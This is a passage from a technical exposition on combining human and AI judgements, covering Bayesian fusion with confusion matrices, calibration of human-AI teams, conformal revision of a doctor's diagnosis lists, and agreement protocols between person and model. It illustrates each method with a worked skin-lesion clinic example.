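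Kerrigan and colleagues avoid this by assuming conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, the person's answer does not depend on the model's output. If the doctor misses one malignant lesion in five, for example, that rate has to be the same for malignant lesions that the model puts at 5% and for those it puts at 95%. The two can still agree most of the time, because both are usually right. Under this assumption the first factor shrinks to p(h | y), an entry in the person's confusion matrix, and the rule becomes

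p(y = j | h = i, m) = φ_ij m_j / (sum over k of φ_ik m_k)

Here φ_ij is how often the person answers i when the truth is j, and m_j is the model's corrected probability for j. In one of the paper's examples, a person labelled a distorted photograph of a bear "dog". The model's probability for "bear" was 78% and the combined probability was 74%, so the team's answer was correct.

### The clinic calculation

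When there are two possible answers, working in odds and multiplying by likelihood ratios is easier. The model's 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Suppose the doctor says "malignant" for 80% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones, a lower false-alarm rate than the doctor had in the earlier confusion matrix. A call of "malignant" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8, and raises the odds to 3.4, a probability of 77%.

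Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 lesions to which the model assigns a 30% chance of malignancy, 300 are malignant and 700 are benign. The doctor calls 240 of the malignant lesions and 70 of the benign ones malignant, so 240 of those 310 lesions, or 77%, are malignant.

The entry for an earlier melanoma has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 if the clinic allows for errors in the record, and 3 if it takes the entry at face value. Multiplying the odds by these ratios gives a probability of 84% in the first case and 91% in the second.

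All of this assumes that the doctor's call is independent of the photograph. If the doctor relies on the same visual cues as the model, the false-alarm rate of 10% is misleading, because it is an average over all benign lesions, most of which look harmless. Benign lesions to which the model gives a 30% chance of malignancy look suspicious, and the doctor may call them malignant more often. Suppose that, among all lesions the model puts at 30%, the doctor says "malignant" for 75% of the malignant ones and 25% of the benign ones. A "malignant" call then multiplies the odds of malignancy by only 3, and the three sources together give a 67% probability of malignancy.

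| Evidence | Doctor says "malignant" | Doctor says "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Model and doctor, independent | 77% | 9% |
| Plus the record, errors counted | 84% | 13% |
| Plus the record, at face value | 91% | 22% |
| All three, errors counted, doctor and model using the same cues | 67% | 18% |

If a clinic orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 20%, the choice among these assumptions affects its decision only when the doctor says "benign". In that case, the clinic would send the patient home at 13% but order a biopsy at 22%, and those two figures differ only in whether they allow for false entries in the database.

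### Results on labelled images

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of photographs that online workers had labelled. CIFAR-10H contains small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet-16H contains pictures in 16 categories, distorted by different amounts of noise. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for some of their models. The "labels only" column shows results for a version of the rule that used the model's top answer without its probabilities.

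| Images and model | Person | Model | Combined, labels only | Combined, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, least noise, VGG-19 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, most noise, VGG-19 | 39.8 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 19.6 |

The full rule outperformed both members of the team in every row, including rows where the model was the weaker member. The labels-only version gained nothing on CIFAR-10H. When two labels conflict, there is no third label to break the tie, and the model's probabilities help to show when its label is likely to be wrong.

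Ten marked examples were enough for the combination to beat both the person and the model on these images. That is surprisingly few for a confusion matrix with at least 100 cells, but they were enough because the method starts from a guess that the person is about as accurate as the model was on its training images and that the model is probably overconfident. The guess suited online workers labelling photographs, but a clinic would need more than ten cases to find out whether it suited a particular doctor.

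The team's answer depends on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose the model correctly gives a lesion a 20% chance of being malignant, and the doctor calls it malignant. The doctor's call multiplies the odds by 8, from 0.25 to 2, so the combined probability is 67% and the team answers "malignant". An overconfident version of the model that squared its odds would give the lesion a 6% chance, and the same call from the doctor would raise that to only 33%. The team would then answer "benign", even though both versions of the model answer "benign" on their own. Kerrigan and colleagues saw this pattern when they changed a model's temperature without changing its answers. With an overconfident model, the team's error rate moved toward the model's, and with an underconfident one it moved toward the person's.

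### Evidence counted twice

The rule extends to any number of sources by multiplying in one ratio for each, so the error from repeated evidence grows with every repeat. If n sources pass on the same piece of evidence with a ratio of L, the correct factor is L, but the software uses L to the power n. For example, the 2022 letter reported a melanoma, and two later summaries repeat it. Software that treats them as three independent entries multiplies by 1.6 three times. Before the doctor's judgement is included, this raises the model's 30% to 62%, whereas a single entry would have raised it to 40%.

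Overlap between a doctor's judgement and the other sources is harder to find than copied documents, which software can detect. If the doctor calls the lesion malignant partly because they have read about the earlier melanoma, multiplying by the record's ratio afterwards counts the history twice. A similar problem arises if the doctor looks at the model's 30% before deciding, because the call then depends directly on the model's output.

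A person and a model may find the same cases hard even when they work separately. Kerrigan and colleagues measured this with conditional mutual information, which is zero when two sets of answers are unrelated once the truth is known. On CIFAR-10H it was 0.03 to 0.04 bits, close to independence. On ImageNet-16H it was about 0.12 bits with the least noise and above 0.3 bits with the most. The assumption of independence was therefore least accurate on the images that neither the person nor the model could make out, and a clinic would presumably most want a second judgement on difficult cases.

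In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, who collected ImageNet-16H, estimated the correlation between the confidence underlying different judges' answers. It was about 0.4 between a person and a model, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. By this measure, a person and a model are far from independent but less correlated than two people, so a model that is somewhat less accurate than a person can be a better partner than a second person. The advantage disappears if the model is much less accurate. With AlexNet, the weakest network, the mixed pair did not always beat two people.

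### A cautious rule for measurements

Correlated errors are also a problem when engineers merge numerical readings from several sensors. Suppose two programs each estimate the width of a lesion with an error variance of 1 mm². If their errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has an error variance of 0.5 mm². If both programs use the same blurred photograph and make the same error, the variance stays at 1 mm². In general, if the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2 mm², but often nobody knows ρ.

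Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is a way to merge estimates without knowing it. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of one quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, it uses

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P × [w·x₁/P₁ + (1 − w)·x₂/P₂]

for some weight w between 0 and 1. The usual formula for independent estimates adds 1/P₁ and 1/P₂ in full. Here the weights share out a total of 1, so evidence that both sources hold cannot count twice. When both variances are 1, as in an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), the merged variance is also 1 whatever the weight. The result is conservative, which means that it never understates the actual error as long as the two original variances were honest. This holds for any correlation, as the review *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* explains.

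For a single quantity the rule is not much use, because the best weight keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other. It becomes useful when the sources are more precise about different quantities. Suppose a photograph gives a lesion's width with a variance of 1 and its depth with a variance of 4, while an ultrasound scan gives the width with a variance of 4 and the depth with a variance of 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes choosing the weight w to minimise a summary of the merged uncertainty, such as the total variance. Here the best weight is one half, which gives a merged variance of 1.6 for both width and depth. The total variance falls from 5 with either source alone to 3.2. If the clinic knew that the errors were independent, it could reduce the total to 1.6.

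That difference comes from not knowing how the sources are correlated. *State Estimation* (2026) criticises covariance intersection as pessimistic because it cannot use independent information even when the sources have some. But Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that it gives the tightest possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, so there is little room to improve it in that case without learning more about the correlation. With three or more estimates, a tighter bound may exist.

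The counterpart for probabilities is a weighted geometric average, although its guarantee is weaker. If two models give probabilities of 30% and 60% for a lesion, the odds are 0.43 and 1.5. With equal weights, the merged odds are the square root of their product, 0.8, which is a probability of 45%. If both models give 30%, the merged probability is also 30%, so agreement never adds confidence. This is appropriate for two copies of one model, but it discards useful evidence when a model and a blood test agree.

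### Whose calibration survives

A combined probability of 77% should match the frequency among similar lesions, but a doctor and a model group lesions differently. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that when a person and a model are each calibrated for their own groups, the combined probability can remain calibrated for the model's groups but, under fairly general conditions, does not remain calibrated for the person's. With the rule of Kerrigan and colleagues, calibration for the model's groups also requires the two groupings to be independent given the true answer.

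The person's calibration is lost because a one-word answer leaves out how confident they are. The combining software receives the model's probabilities, but only "malignant" or "benign" from the doctor. Suppose that among the 310 lesions in the clinic calculation that the doctor called malignant, the doctor was nearly certain about 200 and only leaning that way on the other 110. If 180 of the first group and 60 of the second are malignant, the true rates are 90% and 55%. The combined rate of 77% is correct for the 310 as a whole but wrong for each group, and the doctor could have told the groups apart. A confusion matrix does not help, because it also averages over the doctor's levels of confidence.

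Nalisnick and colleagues measured the loss in a simulation. The person and the model each observed a number from 0 to 3, and higher numbers made a positive outcome more likely, from 12% when both were 0 to 96% when both were 3. The combination used the best possible rule for the information it received. Its expected calibration error was zero within the model's groups, but within the person's groups it was 0.09 when the two numbers were related and 0.14 when they were independent. An independent person brings more new information to the team, even though a one-word answer passes on only part of it, so the larger error does not make independence a disadvantage.

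Overlap between the doctor's information and the model's causes a different error. In the extreme case, the model already uses everything the doctor can see and its 30% is exactly right. The doctor's call then adds no information, so the probability should stay at 30%, but the rule still multiplies the odds by 8 and reports 77%. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this overconfidence must occur whenever the model is already the best possible predictor, some doubt remains and the person's answers are better than guesses. Improving the model can therefore make the combined probability worse if the rule stays the same.

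They looked for this effect in ImageNet-16H, which contains 28,997 classifications by 145 people. They varied the temperature of a VGG-19 network to produce versions with the same answers but different calibration, then combined each version with one sampled human label per image. The best-calibrated version never produced the best team, whether they scored the team by accuracy, calibration error or log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. Kerrigan and colleagues had found that a calibrated model made a better partner than clearly overconfident or underconfident versions. Both findings can be true if the best temperature is near, but not equal to, the calibrated one.

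The second test used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images that also records each patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. A neural network classified the images, and other programs stood in for the human partner. When the simulated person had only the age, sex and location, the best-calibrated version of the network produced the best team on all three scores. When the simulated person was a copy of the image network, the worst-calibrated version gave the highest accuracy. A simulated person with both the image and the patient's details did best with the third-best-calibrated version.

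These patterns held when Nalisnick and colleagues corrupted the simulated human partners' answers, either by replacing 10 to 30% of them with wrong ones or by pushing 20 or 40% toward one fixed diagnosis. Seven such settings and two scores gave 14 comparisons per partner. The best-calibrated network produced the best team in all 14 for the partner without the image, but in only one of 42 for the three partners who had it.

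No doctor took part in the HAM10000 test, which used simulated partners. A partner who knows the patient's age but never sees the skin is not much like a doctor. A doctor in a clinic looks at the lesion and also knows the patient's history, so the simulated partner with both kinds of information is a closer match. For that partner, improving the model's calibration did not reliably improve the team's performance.

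Combining a person's judgement with a model's output can improve the team's answer while making the probability attached to it less trustworthy, which matters to a clinic that acts on a 20% cutoff. On ImageNet-16H with the most noise, Kerrigan and colleagues' method of combining the two made fewer mistakes than the calibrated VGG-19 network alone, but its expected calibration error was higher, at 0.085 against 0.073. With the least noise, where person and model overlapped less, combining reduced the calibration error from 0.072 to 0.040.

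### Why calibrated members do not guarantee a good team

If a doctor stated probabilities instead of verdicts, and both the doctor and the model were perfectly calibrated, it might seem that some sensible formula would always produce a decent team. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that none does. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

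- There are two possible answers, and the team's score is the share of cases it gets right.
- Two or more members each give a calibrated probability.
- A fixed formula, with no element of chance, turns those probabilities into an answer and uses nothing else.

Peng and colleagues call a formula reliable if the team is never less accurate than its *least* accurate member, whatever the cases are like. This is a very low standard, but the only formulas that meet it use the same member's answer every time, with two exceptions. If that member gives a probability of exactly 50%, the formula can give either answer, as long as it always gives the same one. If another member is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the formula can use that member's answer instead.

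An invented set of 200 lesions shows how averaging fails.

| Lesions | Truth | Doctor | Model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Benign | 78% | 33% | 56% |
| 70 | Malignant | 78% | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | Malignant | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 20 | Benign | 33% | 78% | 56% |
| 70 | Malignant | 100% | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | Malignant | 33% | 100% | 67% |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. The doctor gives 90 lesions a 78% probability of being malignant, and 70 of them are. The doctor gives another 30 lesions a 33% probability, and 10 of them are malignant. The model's counts are the same. If any probability above 50% is treated as "malignant", the doctor and the model each make 30 mistakes. Averaging their probabilities leads to 40 mistakes, because all the benign lesions are then classified as malignant. Following whichever of the two is more confident also leads to 40.

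Calibration describes what a 78% from the doctor means on average, but not what it means when the model's estimate is 33%. In this example, that combination always means a benign lesion. Someone who had recorded both estimates and the biopsy results would notice the pattern and could avoid every mistake. According to Peng and colleagues, successful methods fall outside the theorem because they have either independence between the members or data on how their estimates and the true answers occur together. A formula that uses only the two percentages has neither. Kerrigan and colleagues relied on independence and used past answers to estimate the person's error rates.

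The theorem rules out only a guarantee across every possible set of cases, so averaging may still work well on the patients a particular clinic sees. It does not obviously extend to more than two diagnoses, and it depends on scoring the team by its share of right answers. Under squared error, which the Brier score uses, the average never scores worse than the worst member. In the example, the average's error is 0.08 and each member's is 0.11, even though the average makes more wrong calls. A clinic that treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy is using neither score, and Peng and colleagues leave other ways of counting mistakes as an open question.

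The exception for certainty suggests a modest division of labour in which one member decides and the other steps in only for obvious errors. The second member has to be certain; calibrated 95% confidence is not enough, because the cases where it has that confidence may be exactly the ones where the first member knows better.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to keep a separate confusion matrix for each range of the model's output, which estimates the factor that Kerrigan and colleagues left out by assumption. A clinic would then see that the doctor's "malignant" has a ratio of 3, not 8, for lesions the model puts near 30%. This method needs many cases. The 100 biopsied lesions in the earlier example included 20 malignant ones, and dividing them among five ranges would leave about four in each. Kerrigan and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which learns the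 combination from the data with fewer assumptions. It made slightly fewer mistakes in some tests but required far more labelled examples.

Another approach uses an explicit statistical model of the overlap. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) does this for classifiers or experts that each give probabilities. Its method reduces to ordinary independent fusion when the correlation is zero. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) handles experts who give only a verdict. Its system learns which experts tend to agree with one another and with the classifier, then asks only those whose answers would be most informative. On four image-classification tasks, two of them medical, it predicted the panel's majority verdict without error while consulting fewer experts than the alternative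 methods.

The extra realism requires more computation and data. The answer has no formula, so Kelly and colleagues' software approximates it by drawing thousands of random samples or more, and repeats this as cases arrive. With one model, five doctors and ten diagnoses, it has to learn 1,431 correlations. It also treats the experts' majority verdict as the truth. That makes sense if the aim is to save the experts' time, but a mistake shared by the whole panel would count as correct.

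A simpler option is to keep the combining rule and correct its output. For VGG-19 on the noisiest images, Kerrigan and colleagues applied a second temperature to the combined probabilities and reduced the calibration error from 0.085 to 0.045. The correction does not change any of the team's answers, and like any temperature it can fail when the mix of cases changes. A clinic without enough data for even this could raise the doctor's ratio to a power below 1. A power of one half turns 8 into 2.8, close to the 3 in the clinic calculation. The power is then a guess, and if the doctor really is independent, reducing the ratio discards good evidence.

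Collecting more information from the person may improve accuracy more, for the effort, than any of these corrections. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest asking the same person for several answers, which would gradually reveal how sure that person is, but few doctors would agree to diagnose the same lesion repeatedly. Asking how confident they are takes a few seconds. In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, people rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. On the noisiest images, a combination that used only the two labels was right 63.6% of the time, and adding the person's rating raised this to 68.6%. When the combination already used the model's probabilities and a correction for each side's typical errors, the rating still raised accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8%.

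The clinic can also reduce the overlap itself. A doctor who records what the lesion feels like and whether it has changed adds evidence that the photograph lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues consider combination better suited than delegation to cases where the person has a lot of information that the model lacks. The clinic would still have to estimate a ratio for each finding. To avoid counting the record twice, the doctor could make a first judgement before opening the patient's file, but may then not think to ask about the history.

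## Letting person and model revise each other's answers

A combining rule takes one answer from the person and one from the model, and neither can respond to the other. In a conversation, a doctor can reconsider after seeing the model's estimate, and the model can update on the doctor's reply. The exchange can also lead either of them to abandon a correct answer. Some researchers handle this risk by limiting how often the model may remove a correct answer that the person already had. Others study conversations that continue until both sides agree, and ask how long that takes and how accurate the agreed answer is.

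### One proposal, one revision

In the simplest exchange, a person proposes a list of possible answers, and a model removes some and adds others. The method that Noorani and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 looks for the shortest final list that meets two requirements:

Pr(right answer removed | it was on the person's list) ≤ h

Pr(right answer added | it was not on the person's list) ≥ r

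The clinic chooses the limit h and the target r. If h is 5% and r is 70%, the model may remove up to one in twenty of the right answers that doctors propose, and it must supply at least seven in ten of the right answers they miss. Noorani and colleagues call the second requirement "complementarity", using the word more narrowly than when it means that a team outperforms its best member.

They prove that the best list comes from applying two cutoffs to the model's probabilities, a low one for answers the person proposed and usually a higher one for all others. Every answer takes up one place on the list however probable it is, so including the most probable answers first meets each requirement with the fewest places. If the cutoffs are 10% and 40% and the doctor proposes B and D, the list includes B and D only if the model gives each at least 10%, and any other answer only if the model gives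 it at least 40%.

| Answer | Model's probability | Proposed by the doctor? | Cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | No | 40% | Added |
| B | 30% | Yes | 10% | Kept |
| C | 15% | No | 40% | Left out |
| D | 5% | Yes | 10% | Removed |

The final list is A and B. The doctor's proposal made the difference for B, which at 30% would not have qualified without it.

Both cutoffs are calculated from past cases, using the same ranking argument as ordinary conformal prediction. The lower cutoff uses cases where the person's list contained the right answer, and the higher one uses cases where it did not. A good doctor therefore supplies little data for the higher cutoff. If the doctor misses one diagnosis in twenty, 200 past cases contain only ten misses.

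The proof that no shorter list could achieve the two error rates assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right and that the person's list depends only on inputs the model also has. A doctor who has felt the lesion has information the model lacks, so a shorter list may exist. The error rates hold even if these assumptions fail, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

### What the revised lists achieved

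Noorani and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-16H, the noisy photographs used in the combination experiments, and on DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patient records. Each table entry gives the share of lists that contained the right answer, followed by the average list length. The researchers chose the error rate for the model alone so that its lists would contain the right answer about as often as the revised ones.

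| Task | Proposed list | Revised list | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisiest photographs, one answer proposed | 72%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.36 | 88%, 1.48 |
| Noisiest photographs, two proposed | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5, one proposed | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5, two proposed | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, two proposed | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |

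The revised lists contained the right answer more often than the proposals did in every row, and they were shorter than the model's own lists. Much of the improvement over the proposals follows from the settings. In the second row, the proposals were right 80% of the time, and the method kept about 95% of those right answers and recovered about 70% of the rest, which gives 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 90%. The experiment's contribution is the list length needed to reach that rate. Using the proposals shortened GPT-5's lists by less than one answer on average, but it cut the average length by two-thirds with the weaker GPT-4o.

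No doctor or other user took part. The proposals for the photographs were the labels several online workers had chosen most often, which are probably better than one person's guess. The proposals for the patients came from a rule-based diagnostic program. The results therefore show how well the arithmetic works on fixed lists, but not how people would write lists if they knew a model would edit them.

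### People who change their habits

A doctor who learns that the model rarely misses common moles may stop listing them, after which the old cutoffs no longer fit. The online version of the method adjusts the cutoffs each time the right answer to a case becomes known. If the doctor's list contained the right answer, only the lower cutoff changes; otherwise, only the higher one does.

Suppose the lower cutoff is 10%, the limit h is 5% and the step size, which controls how fast the cutoffs move, is 0.05. If the model wrongly removes the right answer, the cutoff falls by 0.05 × 0.95, to 5.25%, so that the model keeps similar answers next time. If the model keeps the right answer, the cutoff rises by 0.05 × 0.05, to 10.25%. One fall offsets nineteen rises, so over time the error rate settles at 5%, whatever the doctor does.

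Noorani and colleagues tested this by switching from two proposed answers per photograph to three partway through, and separately by changing the amount of noise. The adjustable cutoffs stayed close to their targets in both tests, while fixed ones drifted away and did not recover.

With these settings, the method guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of 5% only after about 2,100 cases in which the doctor had the right answer. A step size of 0.5 reduces this to about 300, but a single error then moves the cutoff by almost 48 points. The method also needs the right answer after each case, which a clinic usually has only for lesions it biopsies.

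### Several rounds of conversation

Once the doctor can reply to the revised list, the model's first edit affects what the doctor proposes next. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such conversations. In each round, the person gives a list and a written message, and the AI system responds with its own list and message. The person decides when to stop. The algorithm controls only the AI system's lists and makes no assumptions about what either side writes.

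What counts as harm is less obvious in a conversation, because a doctor might propose melanoma in the first round, drop it in the second and want it back in the third. The user therefore chooses a rule, such as requiring the AI system to keep the right answer if it is on the doctor's current list, if it was on the last two lists, or if the doctor proposed it at any point. A conversation counts as a failure if the system breaks the rule in any round. The cutoffs change only between conversations.

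This guarantee is looser than the one for a single revision because it counts failures as a share of all conversations. If the doctor has the right answer in half of the conversations, a 5% limit allows the system to remove it in up to 10% of that half.

Noorani and colleagues first simulated the conversations. GPT-4o-mini played a physician who saw the patient's details and first symptoms, and DeepSeek-Chat played an assistant who saw further clinical evidence. When the researchers allowed more harm, the simulated physician abandoned more of its correct first guesses. However, they had told it that the assistant had evidence it lacked and that it should not "stubbornly repeat" its previous answer, so its behavior shows little about how far real physicians would give in.

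They then ran a study with 50 online workers, who completed 20 trials each. A participant saw a cluttered image for one second and gave a range of three whole numbers for how many triangles, squares or stars it contained. An AI assistant, which had a badly degraded copy of the image, gave its own list of possible counts. The participant saw the image again for half a second, revised the range, received a second list and gave a final answer. The assistant had three versions with different error limits, and each participant used one of them.

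In the version with a 5% harm limit, participants who began with the right count abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the assistant listed it and in 35.3% when the assistant omitted it. In a version with a 30% harm limit, participants who began without the right count ended with it in 35.8% of trials when the assistant listed it and in 6.4% when the assistant omitted it. They therefore failed to adopt the right count in about two-thirds of the trials where the assistant listed it.

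Those gaps probably overstate the assistant's influence. It would tend to leave out the right count on difficult images, where people are more likely to change their minds anyway. Comparing the three versions is fairer, because participants received them at random. People abandoned more right answers under the looser harm limit and recovered more under the stricter recovery target, but each version had only about 17 participants. There was also no group without an assistant, and everyone saw the image twice, so an improvement from the first answer to the last could have come from the second look.

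### Aumann's agreement theorem

Noorani and colleagues chose not to aim for agreement. They argue that person and model should not be treated as equals, because the person answers for the decision and chooses whether to consult the system at all. The older theory of conversations, which does treat them as equals, begins with a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976.

Aumann considered two people who start from the same prior, meaning they assign the same probability to every possible state of the world, then learn different things and update perfectly by Bayes' rule. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal.

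A small example shows how bare numbers can carry evidence. Suppose the doctor and the model both know these figures for 400 past lesions.

| | Feels firm | Feels soft |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph suspicious | 80 of 100 malignant | 40 of 100 malignant |
| Photograph unremarkable | 30 of 100 malignant | 10 of 100 malignant |

For a new patient, the model has a suspicious photograph and gives 60% (120 of 200). The doctor has felt a soft lesion and on that alone would have said 25%. The model would have given 20% for an unremarkable photograph, so the doctor can infer that the photograph was suspicious and replies 40%. The doctor would have replied 80% if the lesion were firm, so the model can infer that it is soft and also moves to 40%. After three numbers, both have reached the estimate they would have made with all the evidence.

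Real disagreements rarely end like this. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, lists some of the reasons: people discard evidence they dislike, interpret the same claim differently, argue for fun and doubt each other's honesty. He also points out that a perfectly rational conversation would look strange. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies that it is 90%, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though few people expect a friend to change their mind that much.

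Aaronson proved that the conversation need not take too long. Two such people can come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages of two bits each, however much each of them knows. He also showed that agents with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians, but the calculation needed for the messages grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), a number that reaches a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. He calls the procedure "still not practical".

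### Calibration within a conversation

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replaced the perfect Bayesians with parties that only need to be calibrated in a particular way. They call the condition conversation calibration. In every round, and for every pair of values v and v′, it requires

Pr(malignant | own estimate is v, other's last estimate was v′) = v

For example, when the model gives 30% and the doctor replies 60%, six in ten of those lesions should be malignant. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. In the invented set of 200 lesions where averaging failed, a calibrated doctor who replied 78% to the model's 33% would fail the test, because all of those lesions were benign.

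The condition forces agreement because every substantial disagreement has to make the estimates more accurate. When the doctor replies 60% to the model's 30%, and 60% is the true rate for such cases, the average squared error on them falls by (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.09. More generally, a reply that differs by at least ε lowers the error by at least ε². If at least a share δ of all cases is still under discussion, the error over all cases falls by at least ε²δ per round. It can't start above 1 or end below 0, so at most a share δ of conversations can last beyond

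1/(ε²δ) rounds

With ε and δ both 0.1, nine in ten conversations end within 1,000 rounds with the two estimates no more than ten percentage points apart. The limit is lower if the first estimates are good. It falls to 80 rounds for a model that starts with a Brier score of 0.08, like the earlier forecaster with two levels, because there is little error left to remove.

Perfect Bayesians with the right prior satisfy the condition, so the result includes Aaronson's bound as a special case. The result also covers parties that have no prior, because the condition concerns only how their estimates compare with outcomes over many cases.

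Doctors may prefer to name an action, such as "biopsy" or "wait", instead of a number. In Collina and colleagues' version for actions, the doctor and the model agree once each estimates that the other's action is at most ε worse than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each disagreement now improves the average result by ε instead of ε², so the bound falls to about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the example.

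### A billion cases

Collina and colleagues also show how to make any existing model conversation-calibrated. The model's first estimate stays the same. After that, the software keeps a separate running correction for each round and each narrow band of the doctor's last estimate, and it updates a correction whenever the outcome of a matching case becomes known.

Dividing past cases so finely requires an enormous number of them. The total grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is the cube of the number of rounds. Before constants, the example needs on the order of a billion cases (the paper counts them in days, with one case per day). A clinic that sees 1,000 lesions a year would need about a million years to collect that many. One of the proofs also has a constant of 24 inside the cube, which would multiply the total by almost 14,000.

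The table compares the two versions. The figures for actions assume two actions, a single yes-or-no outcome and correction software used by both parties. They omit constants and a logarithmic factor.

| | ε and δ both 0.1 | ε and δ both 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers: rounds | 1,000 | 125 |
| Numbers: cases needed | 1 billion | 2 million |
| Actions: rounds | 100 | 25 |
| Actions: cases needed | 320,000 | 20,000 |

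The number of cases grows with the fifth power of the number of actions, so a choice among four actions would need 32 times as many cases as a choice between two. These numbers are guaranteed to be enough for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an adversary. An ordinary clinic might manage with far fewer, but the theorems do not give a number for that case.

With the simple correction algorithm that Collina and colleagues use for numbers, the model's later estimates depend on the round, the doctor's last number and past outcomes, but no longer on the photograph. If the doctor's 60% has usually been right at that point in the conversation, the model will move to about 60%. What the photograph showed can affect the final estimate only if the doctor took the model's first number into account. The guarantee still holds, but the model is closer to learning when to defer to the doctor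 than to examining the lesion again.

### Agreeing without knowing

In the theory's standard counterexample, each party has evidence that is useless without the other's. Suppose the model sees a photograph of a lesion and the doctor feels it. The lesion is malignant exactly when it looks suspicious and feels soft, or looks unremarkable and feels firm. If all four combinations are equally common, the chance of malignancy is 50% given either the photograph or touch alone. The doctor and the model both give 50%, agree at once and stop. Both are perfectly calibrated, even within the conversation, but if either had described their evidence, the other would have known the answer for certain.

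*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) identifies a condition that rules this out. Roughly, each party's evidence must be worth less to someone who already has the other's, and this must remain true as the conversation narrows down what each could have seen. When the condition holds, two Bayesians who are close to agreement are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. The counterexample violates it by a wide margin, because touch has no value alone but determines the answer once the photograph is known. Without the condition, the agreed estimate may be "far from" the fully informed one, according to a chapter on this result in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

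*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) guarantees more without assuming a particular prior. Its method requires each party to keep using its own evidence throughout the conversation. This means that, among all cases with the same last two estimates, no simple formula based on that party's own observations should have done better than the estimate it gave. If "simple" means linear, the result of the conversation is about as accurate as the best linear formula that uses both parties' observations, even though neither party sees the other's. The theorem guarantees nothing for the counterexample, in which the meaning of one sign reverses depending on the other, because no linear formula can express that relationship.

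Agreement can also be uninformative simply because the person defers to the model. A doctor who always repeats a calibrated model's number is conversation-calibrated and agrees in the second round, but the patient gains nothing from the doctor's examination. The guarantee of improved accuracy does not rule this out, because it compares the final estimate only with the model's first estimate and the doctor's first reply, which the doctor gives after seeing the model's number. Unlike the limit on harm in Noorani and colleagues' method, it makes no comparison with what the doctor would have said alone.

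Both parties may also rely on the same faulty record. Aaronson's analysis explicitly leaves out whether the estimate they agree on matches reality. Conversation calibration depends on real outcomes, but only averaged over many cases, so it cannot show that a particular agreement is right.

### Do people or AI agents meet the conditions?

None of these studies measured whether people are conversation-calibrated, and the counting experiment could not have done so because its participants gave ranges without probabilities. Li and colleagues' experiment on predicting incomes gives reason to doubt that people are, because participants' confidence moved toward the AI's while their accuracy stayed the same. A doctor who moves toward the model's number in that way, without new evidence, would generally not be conversation-calibrated.

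Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested the idea on AI agents, and describe such drift with a formula. If p is the estimate that an agent's evidence supports and q is the other agent's last estimate, the agent reports

½ + c(p − ½) + λ(q − ½)

where c measures overconfidence or underconfidence and λ is the pull toward the other agent. With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, an agent whose evidence supports 70% reports 60% if the other has just given 30%. It also reports 60% if its evidence supports only 50% and the other has given 70%. A correction that uses the report alone cannot distinguish these cases, but one that also uses the previous estimate can. When Shi and colleagues added both distortions to small neural networks that they had trained to solve mazes together, a correction based on both numbers recovered nearly all the lost performance.

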